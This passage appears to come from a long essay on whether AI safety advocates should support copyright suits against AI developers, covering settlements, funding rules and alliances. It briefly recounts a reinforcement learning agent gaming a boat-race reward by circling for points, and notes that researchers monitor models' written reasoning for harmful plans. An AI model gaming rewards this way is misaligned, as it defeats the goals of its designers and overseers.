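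One LessWrong reader disagreed, suggesting that if the United States crippled its own AI industry, its government would become much keener on an international ban. That is possible, but amending the copyright statute, as Hwang and Levine recommend, would be far easier than negotiating a treaty with China.

### Pictures, songs and programming agents

Copyright also affects some kinds of AI more than others. Artists have sued the makers of image generators, and record labels have sued Suno and Udio, which generate songs. These companies are easier targets for lawsuits than the makers of general-purpose chatbots because they depend heavily on copyrighted work and compete directly with its owners, but they are also among the developers least likely to cause human extinction.

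AI safety advocates worry more about agents that can write software, run experiments and help build their successors. Programmers have sued Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub for using their code. But a programming agent can also learn by writing code and checking whether it works, and no rightsholder can charge for that.

### Less text, more trial and error?

In the 2022 discussion, one reader worried that licensing rules might push developers from language models towards reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards. The reader thought language models such as GPT-3, which learn by imitating text, were much more benign but needed far more copyrighted text.

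Such an agent can learn to get the reward without doing what its designers wanted. In 2016 OpenAI trained one to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon and circled there, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

Another reader replied that the first very powerful AI would probably combine a large language model with reinforcement learning. Somebody answered that even that combination would be better than an AI like MuZero, which Google DeepMind trained to play chess and Go without showing it any human games.

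As predicted, frontier developers now combine the two methods, training a model on text and then improving it with reinforcement learning. Expensive text could still shift the balance toward reinforcement learning, because each extra dollar would buy less text. But the effect will be tiny if licences take only 1% or 2% of the budget. Developers also have another reason to make that shift. Hwang and Levine cite an Epoch AI estimate that developers will have used all public human text at some point between 2026 and 2032.

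DeepSeek's R1-Zero had no worked examples to learn reasoning from, and its written reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. Similar problems in other models could make them less safe, because researchers read a model's reasoning to check whether it is planning something harmful. DeepSeek made the next version's reasoning much more readable, partly by first training it on thousands of clear examples. A developer could commission that many examples from scratch, so even fairly strict copyright rules wouldn't prevent this fix.

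The remaining part of the 2022 argument applies mainly to a broad ban on training on unlicensed text. Such a ban would give developers a strong reason to replace human writing wherever they could, which might make their models harder to understand. Ordinary damages and licence fees are too small to have that effect.

### Data for alignment research

Barnett feared that copyright restrictions would keep useful data from alignment researchers, who in 2022 could get almost any data that wasn't private. He compared a model's architecture to marble and data to the sculptor. A law that removes some data for reasons unrelated to safety also rules out some models that researchers might want to make, and nobody knows in advance which ones they will need.

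Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, agreed with him. He thought the best hopes for alignment start with a model that imitates people. He worried that if only a few people's writing were available for training, the model might miss subtler human values, and everyone else would lose the chance to influence it.

Jsevillamol was unconvinced, because the data most useful for alignment, such as people's ratings of a model's answers, usually isn't public. This described developers' practice well. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's attempts. After this training, people preferred a small model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI had paid for the contractors' work, so it didn't need anyone else's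 permission to use it.

Music offers a rough test of Barnett's idea. The record industry has enforced its copyrights more aggressively than visual artists have, and c.trout pointed out that the makers of Dance Diffusion, a music generator, worked under tighter data restrictions than the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Nobody seems to know how to tell whether Dance Diffusion is less aligned. The restrictions probably just made it harder to build.

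The LessWrong user scasper thought the important question was whether a law would hold back alignment research more than risky research, and asked for a concrete scenario in which it would. Research on filtering training data now provides a plausible one. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from a large training dataset and trained models on the rest. The models knew much less about the subject, and it was hard to teach them about it afterwards. This could make open-weight models much safer, because people who download a model can easily remove most other safeguards.

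That kind of experiment requires training models from scratch on hundreds of billions of words. If each page needed a licence, Google could still afford to do it, but a university or nonprofit probably couldn't. So Barnett was right that broad restrictions could obstruct some alignment research, mostly work done outside the large companies.

The plaintiffs are suing commercial developers and aren't asking for anything like this. A nonprofit that studies safety has a better fair use argument than a company selling a chatbot. Advocates could file a brief to ask for a narrow ruling, as suggested earlier for search and scholarship, which could protect safety research too.

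### When a restriction ends

The overhang that Barnett mentioned could build up because developers would keep buying chips and improving their algorithms while a court limited their data. If the limit then disappeared, they could use the added chips and better algorithms to train on all the text they had been missing.

Suppose a ban halves a developer's progress for a year, leaving it six months behind. A higher court then lifts the ban, and the developer retrains its model and catches up completely in two months. It would make eight months' progress in that time, four times the normal pace. Regulators and safety researchers who had got used to slow progress would have very little time to react.

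Lifting a limit on data is unusually likely to cause a jump like this, because text is already on the web or in libraries, and a developer may even have kept a copy. When a government lifts a limit on computing power, a company may still need years to build data centres.

But a copyright case creates an overhang only if it restricts the data developers can train on. Damages don't create one if the developer keeps training. Permanent licence fees don't either, because they are never lifted. A ban on one plaintiff's books creates a small overhang at most, because the developer can use other books in the meantime. The larger risk is a broad injunction that an appeals court, Congress or a late settlement suddenly lifts, and such an order is also the kind that would produce a long delay.

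Developers could adapt to a long ban by inventing algorithms that learn more from less text. These algorithms would still work after the ban ended, and developers could then use them on far more data. This may be the worst kind of overhang, since the restriction itself would have caused part of the progress. One LessWrong reader commenting on the Anthropic case thought a sweeping win for copyright owners would probably increase existential risk, because capabilities might later improve in a way that society wouldn't react to.

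Lifting a ban gradually would make the jump smaller but might not make it safe. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, explained why in a reply to Barnett. She compared the data and computing power needed to build a transformative AI in three ways:

- **Brute force:** developers use roughly today's algorithms on an enormous scale, and the AI probably ends up with goals that nobody chose.
- **Better algorithms without alignment:** developers need fewer resources but make no attempt to give the AI suitable goals.
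- **Better algorithms with alignment:** developers need somewhat more, because safety has a cost.

Kosoy guessed that brute force needs the most resources, though she called her overall conclusion uncertain. If she is right, the ideal limit is high enough to allow aligned AI but too low for brute force. A much stricter limit would prevent all three and gain time. But if a government then relaxed it step by step, developers would for a period have enough resources to build an unaligned AI but not an aligned one.

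A regulator could at least try to estimate where those thresholds are, but a judge in a copyright case has to decide whether a company unlawfully copied somebody's books. Any limit on the company's data will depend on which books are at issue in the case.

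## Whether an alliance with rightsholders would hold

Most rightsholders who sue AI developers want payment and some control over how developers use their work. Few have asked a court for anything that would stop AI development, and several have gone into business with companies they sued. If AI safety advocates back a copyright suit, the plaintiff will probably settle once the offer is good enough, and the advocates will have very little power to prevent it.

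### What the plaintiffs ask for

In its case against OpenAI and Microsoft, The New York Times has made one of the most drastic requests, asking the court to destroy every model and training set that contains its work. The *Third Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in June, keeps that request but drops a trademark claim and a claim about infringement by ChatGPT's users.

The New York Times's account of the harm is mostly about money. The paper earns millions of dollars a year from licences for commercial use, and it complains that OpenAI and Microsoft have used almost a century of its articles without fair compensation. It doesn't object to training as such, since in May 2025 it agreed to let Amazon train AI models on those articles. Asking for ChatGPT's models to be destroyed is also a good way for the paper to negotiate a higher licence fee.

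Bartz, Graeber and Johnson, the writers who sued Anthropic, asked for less. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), they sought money and an order against further infringement, but not the destruction of Claude. They objected that Anthropic had built Claude "without paying writers a cent". They also said the company had "cloaked itself in the rhetoric of 'AI safety'", so a safety organisation that offered to help such plaintiffs might have to explain how it differs from Anthropic.

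The major record labels sued the song generators Suno and Udio in June 2024. Their trade association, the RIAA, announced the suits in *Copyright Infringement Cases Against AI Music Services Seek to Stop Unlicensed Use* (2024) and promised artists and rightsholders control of their works. Its chief executive, Mitch Glazier, said the industry could succeed only "if developers are willing to work together with us", according to TheWrap's *Recording Industry Association Sues AI Companies for Copyright Infringement*. When Universal and Sony updated their claims against Suno in August 2026, they told the court that AI companies and musicians could coexist through licensing.

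| Plaintiffs | Payment | Control over use | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | Damages and the defendants' profits | Permanent injunction against infringement | Destruction of models and training sets containing its work |
| *Bartz* authors | Damages or Anthropic's profits | Permanent injunction against infringement | Not requested |
| Universal and Sony, against Suno | Up to $150,000 a recording, and up to $2,500 each time Suno bypassed YouTube's copy protection | Preliminary and permanent injunctions | Not requested |

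An injunction against infringement could effectively halt Suno, which would have little to train on without recorded music, but a frontier developer could usually comply by removing or replacing the plaintiff's work.

### Artists, unions, publishers and studios

Individual creators are the most likely to refuse a deal. In November 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 each for a three-year licence to train AI on a book. Daniel Kibblesmith, who had published a children's book with the company, said he would probably accept a billion dollars but called the offer "abominable".

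Most writers would settle for much less. In a 2023 Authors Guild survey, 90% of respondents thought developers should pay authors for training on their books, and 65% supported a collective licensing system. When Anthropic settled with the *Bartz* class, copyright owners claimed payment for more than 90% of the books. Those authors could take the money and still wish that nobody had built Claude, but advocates will probably find fairly few plaintiffs who would refuse to settle.

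Some performers care more about protecting their identities than their recordings. In August 2026 a group of them sued Suno under publicity and privacy laws in Illinois and other states. A win could stop Suno from exploiting their identities, but frontier developers don't need singers' voices to build programming agents.

Unions want consent and pay for their members, and they often distrust the companies that own the copyrights. The American Federation of Musicians, which has 70,000 members (Miami Herald, *Musicians shortchanged by AI deals with labels, lawsuit alleges*), sued Universal and Warner in June 2026. It says the labels licensed its members' recordings to Suno and Udio and kept the money. The union relies on a contract clause that requires labels to pay musicians for new uses of recordings.

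Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians' union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner* describes the labels' replies. Universal argues that the clause covers only uses for which another union agreement already sets a rate. Warner accuses the union of suing to gain an advantage in contract talks, where AI is the main issue. The union wants a share of what Suno pays, and nobody in this dispute is asking Suno to stop.

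Publishers and record labels are the best-funded plaintiffs, but they have reason to compromise, because licensing is a large part of their business and they answer to shareholders. Film studios have a further reason, because they hope to use AI to make films more cheaply. When Disney sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, its chief lawyer said the company was "bullish" on AI but that "piracy is piracy". Six months later Disney agreed to invest in OpenAI. The Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, had urged studios to sue AI companies, and it complained that this deal seemed to approve the theft of its members' work.

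### From lawsuits to partnerships

These are some of the larger or more revealing deals:

| Date | Rightsholder | AI company | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Associated Press | OpenAI | Access to part of its news archive, for an undisclosed sum |
| May 2024 | News Corp | OpenAI | Reportedly over $250 million across five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products |
| September 2024 | Lionsgate | Runway | A custom video model trained on the studio's films, price undisclosed |
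| November 2024 | HarperCollins | Microsoft, reportedly | $5,000 a book for three years, split equally with authors who agree |
| May 2025 | New York Times | Amazon | Reportedly $20 million to $25 million a year |
| October 2025 | Universal | Udio | A settlement and licences for a joint service |
| November 2025 | Warner | Udio and Suno | Settlements and licences, sums undisclosed |
| December 2025 | Disney | OpenAI | A planned $1 billion investment and a three-year licence for over 200 characters |

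The Disney deal ended in March 2026 because OpenAI decided to close Sora, the video generator that was going to use the characters, not because Disney changed its mind.

Music companies have moved furthest from suing AI developers to partnering with them. Sixteen months after suing Udio, Universal Music Group (2025) announced a "compensatory legal settlement" with it and a new service that would generate music with AI trained on licensed songs. Music Business Worldwide reported in *Universal Music settles Udio lawsuit, strikes deal for licensed AI music platform* that Udio could keep its existing product available while it prepared the new one. Warner settled with Udio in November 2025 and with Suno a few days later. Warner also sold Suno its concert-listing service, Songkick.

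The rightsholders did win changes. Suno agreed to retire its unlicensed models (AI Law Wiki's *UMG Recordings Inc v Suno Inc*) and to let only paying users download songs (Complete Music Update's *Suno picks up Songkick as part of AI licensing deal*). The companies also promised artists control over whether new AI songs use their voices and compositions (Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes 'landmark' deal with Suno*). This may be a good outcome for musicians, but for someone who wants to slow AI development, it is a modest restriction on one company that now has Warner's help.

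Other rightsholders followed Warner. The music company Believe blocked distribution of Suno songs in April 2026, but by September it was adding its own artists' music to Suno's models. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reports that Suno shares revenue with its partners but would not disclose the terms.

Universal and Sony are still fighting Suno. In September they sued over its new models, arguing that the company had found a roundabout way to train them on unlicensed music (Campbell, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*, 2026). Independent musicians have their own class action (*First Amended Complaint*, 2025). In October the music company Reservoir sued both Suno and Anthropic (Music Business Worldwide, *Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir over songs by Joni Mitchell*, 2026).

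Some plaintiffs keep suing after others settle, but holding out is often a way of bargaining. Universal and Sony negotiated with Suno until the talks stalled in April. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno's licensing talks with major labels in limbo with 'no path forward'* reports that the Financial Times's sources blamed a disagreement over how Suno distributes AI songs, while AI Law Wiki cites fees and equity. On either account, the labels would have dropped the suit for better terms.

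A large publisher or label would probably accept a generous offer from a frontier developer about 95% of the time, while an individual artist who had sued on principle might accept 60% of the time. These are guesses, but the gap is a reason to prefer individual artists as plaintiffs, even though their smaller catalogues give them less power to slow developers down.

### A stake in AI's growth

How a developer pays rightsholders determines whether a settlement gives them an interest in AI's success. A lump sum, like the one Anthropic paid, gives authors no reason to want Anthropic to grow, and they can sue again over later copying.

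An annual fee gives a rightsholder some reason to want the developer to stay in business, but the sums so far are small. Amazon's annual payments to the New York Times equal about 1% of the company's 2024 revenue, and OpenAI's payments to News Corp equal about half a percent of News Corp's. A newspaper is unlikely to campaign for faster AI to protect 1% of its income, especially if it expects to lose more than that in subscriptions and advertising to chatbots.

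Revenue sharing creates a stronger interest. Suno's partners earn more if its sales grow and would lose money if a court shut it down. Owning equity in the company creates an even stronger interest. In 2025 all three major labels were seeking equity in Suno and Udio as well as fees, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by AI Musicpreneur. Warner has not disclosed whether it received any equity. If Disney had gone ahead with its investment, it would have owned part of a frontier developer while suing other AI companies.

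*What Warner Music's settlement with Suno says about the AI bubble* (Oreskovic, 2025) contrasts Warner's quick settlement with an older copyright fight that lasted seven years. Oreskovic thinks the labels settled early because they expect AI to keep growing. Some may just have wanted to avoid legal fees or a bad precedent, but a label that expected Suno to collapse would have had little reason to accept a share of its future revenue.

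A licensed rightsholder still has a reason to sue developers that don't pay, because unlicensed developers undercut those that do. News Corp licensed its journalism to OpenAI, and five months later two of its subsidiaries sued the AI search company Perplexity. Licensing therefore tends to direct rightsholders' opposition at unlicensed developers. Advocates could still find willing plaintiffs, but those plaintiffs would be protecting the market for AI licences, which depends on developers continuing to train models.

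### Bootleggers and Baptists

Political alliances between idealists and people with money at stake are common. The economist Bruce Yandle named them in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), after two groups that supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the bars closed so that customers would buy from them. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws.

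Yandle returned to the theory 16 years later in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* and explained that bootleggers often do better because they pay attention to the details of a rule, while Baptists may care mainly about the principle. Yandle writes that bootleggers "want to limit competition, not intake", so they supported a ban on legal Sunday sales only. A ban on Sunday drinking would have pleased Baptists but ruined the bootleggers' trade.

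His best example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if it burned low-sulphur coal. Most environmental groups celebrated. Eastern mining interests did too, because their coal was dirtier and power companies now had less reason to buy cleaner coal from the West.

In the copyright lawsuits, AI safety advocates would be the Baptists and rightsholders the bootleggers, although the comparison is unfair to an illustrator who sincerely believes that developers wronged her. Rightsholders want to limit unpaid copying, while advocates want to limit AI. This difference matters if developers can buy permission, because rightsholders would then get paid and developers would keep training. Yandle also noted that bootleggers can rely on Baptists to watch for violations. A safety group that tested models for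 memorised novels would be doing this monitoring for publishers without pay.

Idealists can still get what they want under Yandle's theory. In the early 1990s, protection for the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest to logging. This drove up timber prices, and the timber company Weyerhaeuser, which had restricted logging on only 320,000 acres of its own land, reported an 81% rise in quarterly profit. The same restriction also gave environmentalists the habitat protection they wanted. A copyright suit would work this way only if rightsholders refused to license their work to AI developers.

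There are two reasons to be cautious about applying the theory here. Yandle picked his examples because they fit, and he did not count the alliances that turned out differently. He was also writing about regulation, and he thought businesses found it harder to manipulate common law, which judges develop case by case, because unpredictable judges sometimes did shut down polluters. That favours lawsuits, but a plaintiff can settle before the judge decides anything, whereas bootleggers could not sell the bars an exemption from the Sunday law.

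The theory is more worrying for advocates who hope to turn lawsuits into legislation. Yandle argued in 1983 that a rule is hard to repeal once both groups back it, which supports Barnett's concern about getting stuck with poor rules. A safety movement that had campaigned for compulsory licences would also find it awkward to ask Congress for something stricter.

Dudley (2018), in *Bootleggers & Baptists*, adds that the moral arguments that succeed vary greatly between administrations. The need to protect musicians may persuade a government unmoved by extinction risk. Safety advocates could gain from borrowing that argument, but the resulting law would probably be designed to protect musicians.

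### Who can refuse a settlement

A backer who disliked a settlement could rarely stop it. The American Bar Association publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, and nearly every state has adopted a version of them. Three of the rules limit what someone who pays another person's lawyer can do:

- **Rule 1.2(a):** the lawyer must follow the client's decision on whether to settle.
- **Rule 1.8(f):** the lawyer may take a third party's money only if the client gives informed consent, the payer does not interfere with the lawyer's judgment, and the client's information stays confidential.
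- **Rule 5.4(c):** the lawyer may not let the person paying direct or regulate the lawyer's professional judgment.

Suppose a safety group pays $500,000 towards a novelist's suit against OpenAI, and OpenAI offers her $2 million and a licensing deal. She can accept, and her lawyer must help her do so even if the group wants the case to continue. The group may not learn the terms. Universal and Sony sued Suno alongside Warner, but they had to ask the court for the details of Warner's deal with Suno. Suno opposed the request, according to Music In Africa's *Suno opposes disclosure of Warner Music deal in AI copyright case*.

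In a class action, a plaintiff who opposes a settlement may not be able to block it. A federal judge must find the settlement "fair, reasonable, and adequate", but can approve it over the objections of the people who brought the case. Class members may object or opt out, but an outside funder, who is not a class member, can do neither. A judge deciding whether authors got a fair price also has no reason to consider whether the deal slows AI.

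Commercial funders sometimes negotiate a contractual veto over settlements. Burford Capital invested about $140 million in price-fixing suits by the food distributor Sysco and obtained the right to approve settlements. In 2022 it blocked deals it considered too low, and Sysco went to court to get out of the restriction. They eventually agreed that a Burford affiliate would take over the claims. A judge in Minnesota refused to allow this in one case, partly because it would let an investor override the parties' wish to settle, but a judge in Illinois allowed it in another. A veto is therefore possible, but it risks a second lawsuit, and few novelists would agree to it.

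Some states also restrict litigation funding. Older laws against "champerty" forbid outsiders to pay for a suit in return for a share of the winnings, and in 2019 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a funding contract because it broke Kentucky's champerty law. Georgia passed a law in 2025 that bars litigation funders from directing a case. A charity that wants no share of the winnings is in a better position. In 1963 the Supreme Court held, in a case brought by the NAACP, that the First Amendment protects groups that support lawsuits to advance a cause.

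Remmelt Ellen avoided much of this problem by proposing to give creators money unconditionally. That is a realistic basis for an alliance, but it means accepting in advance that the creators may settle.

An advocate has two better ways to influence the outcome. One is to fund a plaintiff who doesn't want to settle, and give her enough money that she doesn't have to. Peter Thiel's money let the wrestler Hulk Hogan take his privacy case against Gawker to trial, where he won a $140 million verdict that pushed the company into bankruptcy. Hogan later settled for $31 million, after Gawker's website had closed. A frontier developer with over $100 billion would be much harder to bankrupt.

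A safety group could instead buy copyrights and sue as their owner, which would let it refuse every settlement offer. It would have to buy real control of the works, because the Ninth Circuit ruled in 2013 that Righthaven, a company that had acquired little more than the right to sue over newspaper articles, could not bring copyright cases. Some state laws also forbid buying claims mainly to sue. Even if the group got past these obstacles, it would control only the works it could afford, and a developer could probably train without them.

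### Where the two sides have worked together

The best-known cooperation between safety advocates and Hollywood was over a safety bill, not copyright. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. Safety groups, including Encode, sponsored it. SAG-AFTRA, the union for screen actors and other performers, urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, and so did more than 125 Hollywood figures, including J.J. Abrams, Mark Hamill and Shonda Rhimes. Their open letter said the bill would protect everyone, not just artists.

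Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, leaving safety advocates with publicity and some famous supporters but no law. That month he also signed two bills backed by SAG-AFTRA, which restrict digital copies of living and dead performers, but the union's success was not because of SB 1047. There is no public sign that the union asked safety advocates for help with copyright in return for supporting SB 1047. Its members had struck for 118 days the year before, partly over AI, and many had their own reasons to distrust the developers.

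In 2025 safety groups, musicians and actors were on the winning side of a dispute over state AI laws. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Safety groups opposed this because it would block state rules on catastrophic risk. Musicians and actors opposed it because it threatened laws such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects people's voices from AI imitation. Child-safety groups, state attorneys general and many Republican governors also objected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

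Copyright was hardly involved, because it is federal law and a ban on state AI laws would not have affected it. But as with the owls, one outcome served both sides. A single vote let Tennessee keep its protection for singers, and within six months California and New York had enacted their frontier AI laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The advocates also had votes and arguments to contribute, whereas in a copyright suit the rightsholder owns the claim and can sell it. Voice actors, safety researchers and others later signed a joint defense of California's training data law for similar reasons.

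Even this alliance nearly broke. Two days before the vote, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to a compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted many state laws on child safety and the use of performers' voices. Musicians could have kept much of what they cared about, but states would have struggled to enforce rules on catastrophic risk. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day, after child-safety groups and other opponents objected that the exemptions were too weak.

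The fight resumed that autumn, when supporters of the ban tried to attach it to a defence bill. They failed again, but in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Safety advocates and performers still share an interest in defending those laws, and licensing deals with developers would not remove it.

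## What backing the suits would do to the field's reputation

AI safety advocates depend heavily on trust, because they warn about a disaster that nobody has seen. If they openly backed copyright suits, they would probably lose some goodwill among AI company staff and defenders of fair use, but very little among the public. If they backed the suits secretly, they could lose far more once somebody found out.

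### People who work at AI companies

A commenter on Remmelt Ellen's 2023 plan warned that "nuisance lawsuits" would alienate sympathetic insiders and convince them that safety advocates were acting in bad faith. The commenter was happy for advocates to protest and lobby for a moratorium, but thought advocates also needed good relations with developers so that insiders could turn public pressure into useful changes. The commenter would have accepted the damage if lawsuits were likely to prevent extinction, but expected them to be only a minor nuisance.

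Ellen replied that friendly relations had helped the companies grow without restraining them. He preferred the methods of animal welfare groups, which publicise a company's failings, draft binding commitments for it and keep up the pressure until it signs. He argued that advocates who are afraid of annoying a chief executive have no bargaining power. The commenter agreed that the old approach had relied too much on insiders but still wanted to combine it with Ellen's.

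By late 2026 many advocates had stopped trying to stay friendly with Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signers call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuse it of using its safety reputation to win over investors and employees. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports the Center's main charges that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while advertising the same ability to investors, has dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and has lobbied to weaken safety bills.

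Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, signed the statement. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he called the company's communications "slimy" (So8res, 2026). A month earlier, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) attacked a federal AI bill that Anthropic had drafted and said he would now reject that sort of compromise even on good terms. After such criticism, an amicus brief against Anthropic is unlikely to be what ruins the advocates' relations with its executives.

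But the 2023 commenter was more worried about ordinary employees, many of whom have since become more sympathetic. Of the 1,134 people who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by 28 July, 533 worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI. Nearly a quarter signed anonymously, perhaps because they feared for their jobs. In September an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned publicly and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Insiders like these help the movement more than they did in 2023. New Jersey congressman Gottheimer cited warnings from "the people building" AI systems when he explained why he wanted mandatory AI rules (Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*).

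Most of these employees are not asking for anything like a copyright suit. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who talked to many of the signers, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). An engineer may still accept that her employer should pay for books it pirated, so a strong piracy claim would probably offend fewer insiders than a weak claim meant mainly to waste the company's time.

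Staff may also soon be among the movement's largest donors. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price in its November stock market debut, and many employees are becoming millionaires. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, notes that many of them can't sell or donate most of their shares until next spring. Suppose they would give safety groups $1 billion a year, and backing copyright suits would deter 1% of that. The movement would lose $10 million a year, about 46 times the total on Ellen's 2023 list. The $1 billion and the 1% are invented, and a movement that chose whom to criticise based on such sums would deserve its critics' suspicion. But the example suggests that staff goodwill could easily be worth more than a few days' delay at one company.

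### Ethics researchers and artists

AI ethics researchers study harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and badly paid data work. Many of them resent the money and attention that go to the risk of extinction. Ellen thought the ethics and safety communities would never like each other, but he hoped that giving money to creators without conditions would "take the intense edge off". Ethics researchers had been supporting creators with little funding of their own.

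One reader liked the general idea but had grown more pessimistic about the feud over the previous year and doubted that a one-sided gesture would achieve much. Ellen asked whether helping creators was a sacrifice, since it would also serve the safety movement's purposes. That benefit gives a safety donor a good reason to pay, but it makes the gift less persuasive as a peace offering. An illustrator who learns that her donor mainly wanted to delay AI may feel used. Letting her spend the money as she likes, and settle if she wants to, would reduce that risk.

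Without a known grant of this kind, nobody can say whether Ellen was right. The November statement is the best evidence that the feud can ease without one. Its signers include:

- Mary Rasenberger, who runs the Authors Guild
- the novelists Joanne Harris and Chuck Wendig
- Ed Newton-Rex, who left Stability AI over its use of copyrighted work and now certifies developers that license their data
- Rumman Chowdhury, who is known for her work on biased algorithms
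- Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who has attacked effective altruism for years

Their names appear alongside those of Soares and the founder of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to stop frontier development. They united against a common opponent, and they only had to sign a paragraph. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said its members "disagree on almost everything", so the coalition may not survive a dispute over money or who gets credit.

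Ethics researchers have often complained that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured short-term reactions to news headlines, so they don't show whether funders or legislators get distracted. They do suggest that ethics researchers and safety advocates compete more for grants than for the public's concern.

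Backing authors' lawsuits could also help counter a more recent suspicion that AI safety serves the AI companies' interests. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes commentators who think the companies talk about extinction to promote their products, to get rivals banned or to distract people from problems such as plagiarism. Alexander replies that researchers outside the companies are just as worried, citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers in which more than half put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or higher. It would be hard to accuse a safety group of serving the companies while it helps novelists sue them over plagiarism.

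The choice of defendant would affect the field's reputation. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the biggest donors to AI safety, were early investors in Anthropic. If either paid for a suit against OpenAI, a cynic could say he was using authors to hurt a competitor of Anthropic's. Money from Anthropic's newly rich employees would raise the same suspicion, and some writers are already hostile to that wealth. Shultz (2026) objects in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* to the effective altruists among those employees having so much money at all.

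### Libraries and civil liberties groups

The outside briefs in the case against OpenAI before Judge Stein show which side each potential ally is on. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, counts 29 for the plaintiffs, 19 for the defendants and 8 for neither. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, Public Knowledge, Authors Alliance and two library associations sided with OpenAI. Rijo reports that the library associations filed jointly with the American Council of the Blind and two technology trade groups.

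These groups fear that wider copyright would harm search, scholarship and libraries, and some work with the industry to oppose it. In the authors' case against Databricks, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) filed a joint brief with Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group. A safety organisation that supported the authors would be opposing a civil liberties group it might want as an ally in a later fight over surveillance or whistleblowers.

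But advocates would gain some allies too. According to Hendrix, the plaintiffs' supporters include the Writers Guilds, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the investigative newsroom ProPublica. PEN America, which defends writers' freedom of expression, and the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, also support them. So civil liberties groups don't all agree about training. Unions and anti-monopoly campaigners may also have more influence in Congress than library associations do.

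Market dilution, which at least 44 of the 56 briefs discuss, is the most divisive issue. Authors Alliance warned Stein that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it", so a rule against flooding the market with AI novels might one day hurt human writers who compete with established ones. A safety group that endorsed the market dilution theory would be taking a position on an issue that these organisations care about deeply but the group does not. It would annoy them much less if it explained to the judge how reliably a developer can remove a book from a model, provided it gave both sides the same answer.

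Disclosure is a safer subject. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, defended California's training data law in court, as safety groups did. Lawrence Lessig may be the ally most worth keeping. He became famous for fighting longer copyright terms, and he signed both the safety groups' brief on the California law and the statement against Anthropic. In 2025 he represented former OpenAI employees who opposed the company's restructuring. He might not mind a narrow brief about pirated books, but a safety movement that campaigned for stronger copyright in general would be opposing much of what he has worked for.

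The Future of Life Institute, one of the best-known safety organisations, announced in its newsletter of 5 November 2026 that it had filed an amicus brief in the New York Times's copyright case. Thirteen days later the institute's founder, Max Tegmark, signed the statement against Anthropic together with Thomas Wolf, whose company Hugging Face distributes open models and datasets. So filing a brief evidently doesn't end cooperation with everyone who cares about open access.

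### Peter Thiel's secret

In 2007 Gawker's technology blog revealed that the investor Peter Thiel was gay. A few years later Thiel began paying lawyers to find and support people with claims against the company, including Hulk Hogan, whose sex tape Gawker had published. Thiel kept his role secret, and the jurors who ruled for Hogan in March 2016 did not know about it.

Forbes revealed Thiel's role that May. He told the New York Times that he had spent about $10 million and that the lawsuits were "less about revenge and more about specific deterrence". Many journalists were appalled that a billionaire could secretly destroy a publication he disliked, and they worried about who would be next. Other people thought Gawker deserved it for publishing the tape. Facebook kept Thiel on its board, and Gawker still went bankrupt.

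His involvement also explained why Hogan's lawyers had dropped a claim that Gawker's insurer might have had to pay for. Most plaintiffs want an insurer to pay because it has more money, but a backer who wants to ruin the defendant does not. A safety donor might have a similar conflict with an author who would rather be paid than see a model deleted. If the donor's role were secret, OpenAI could later say that the author's lawyers had been working for someone else.

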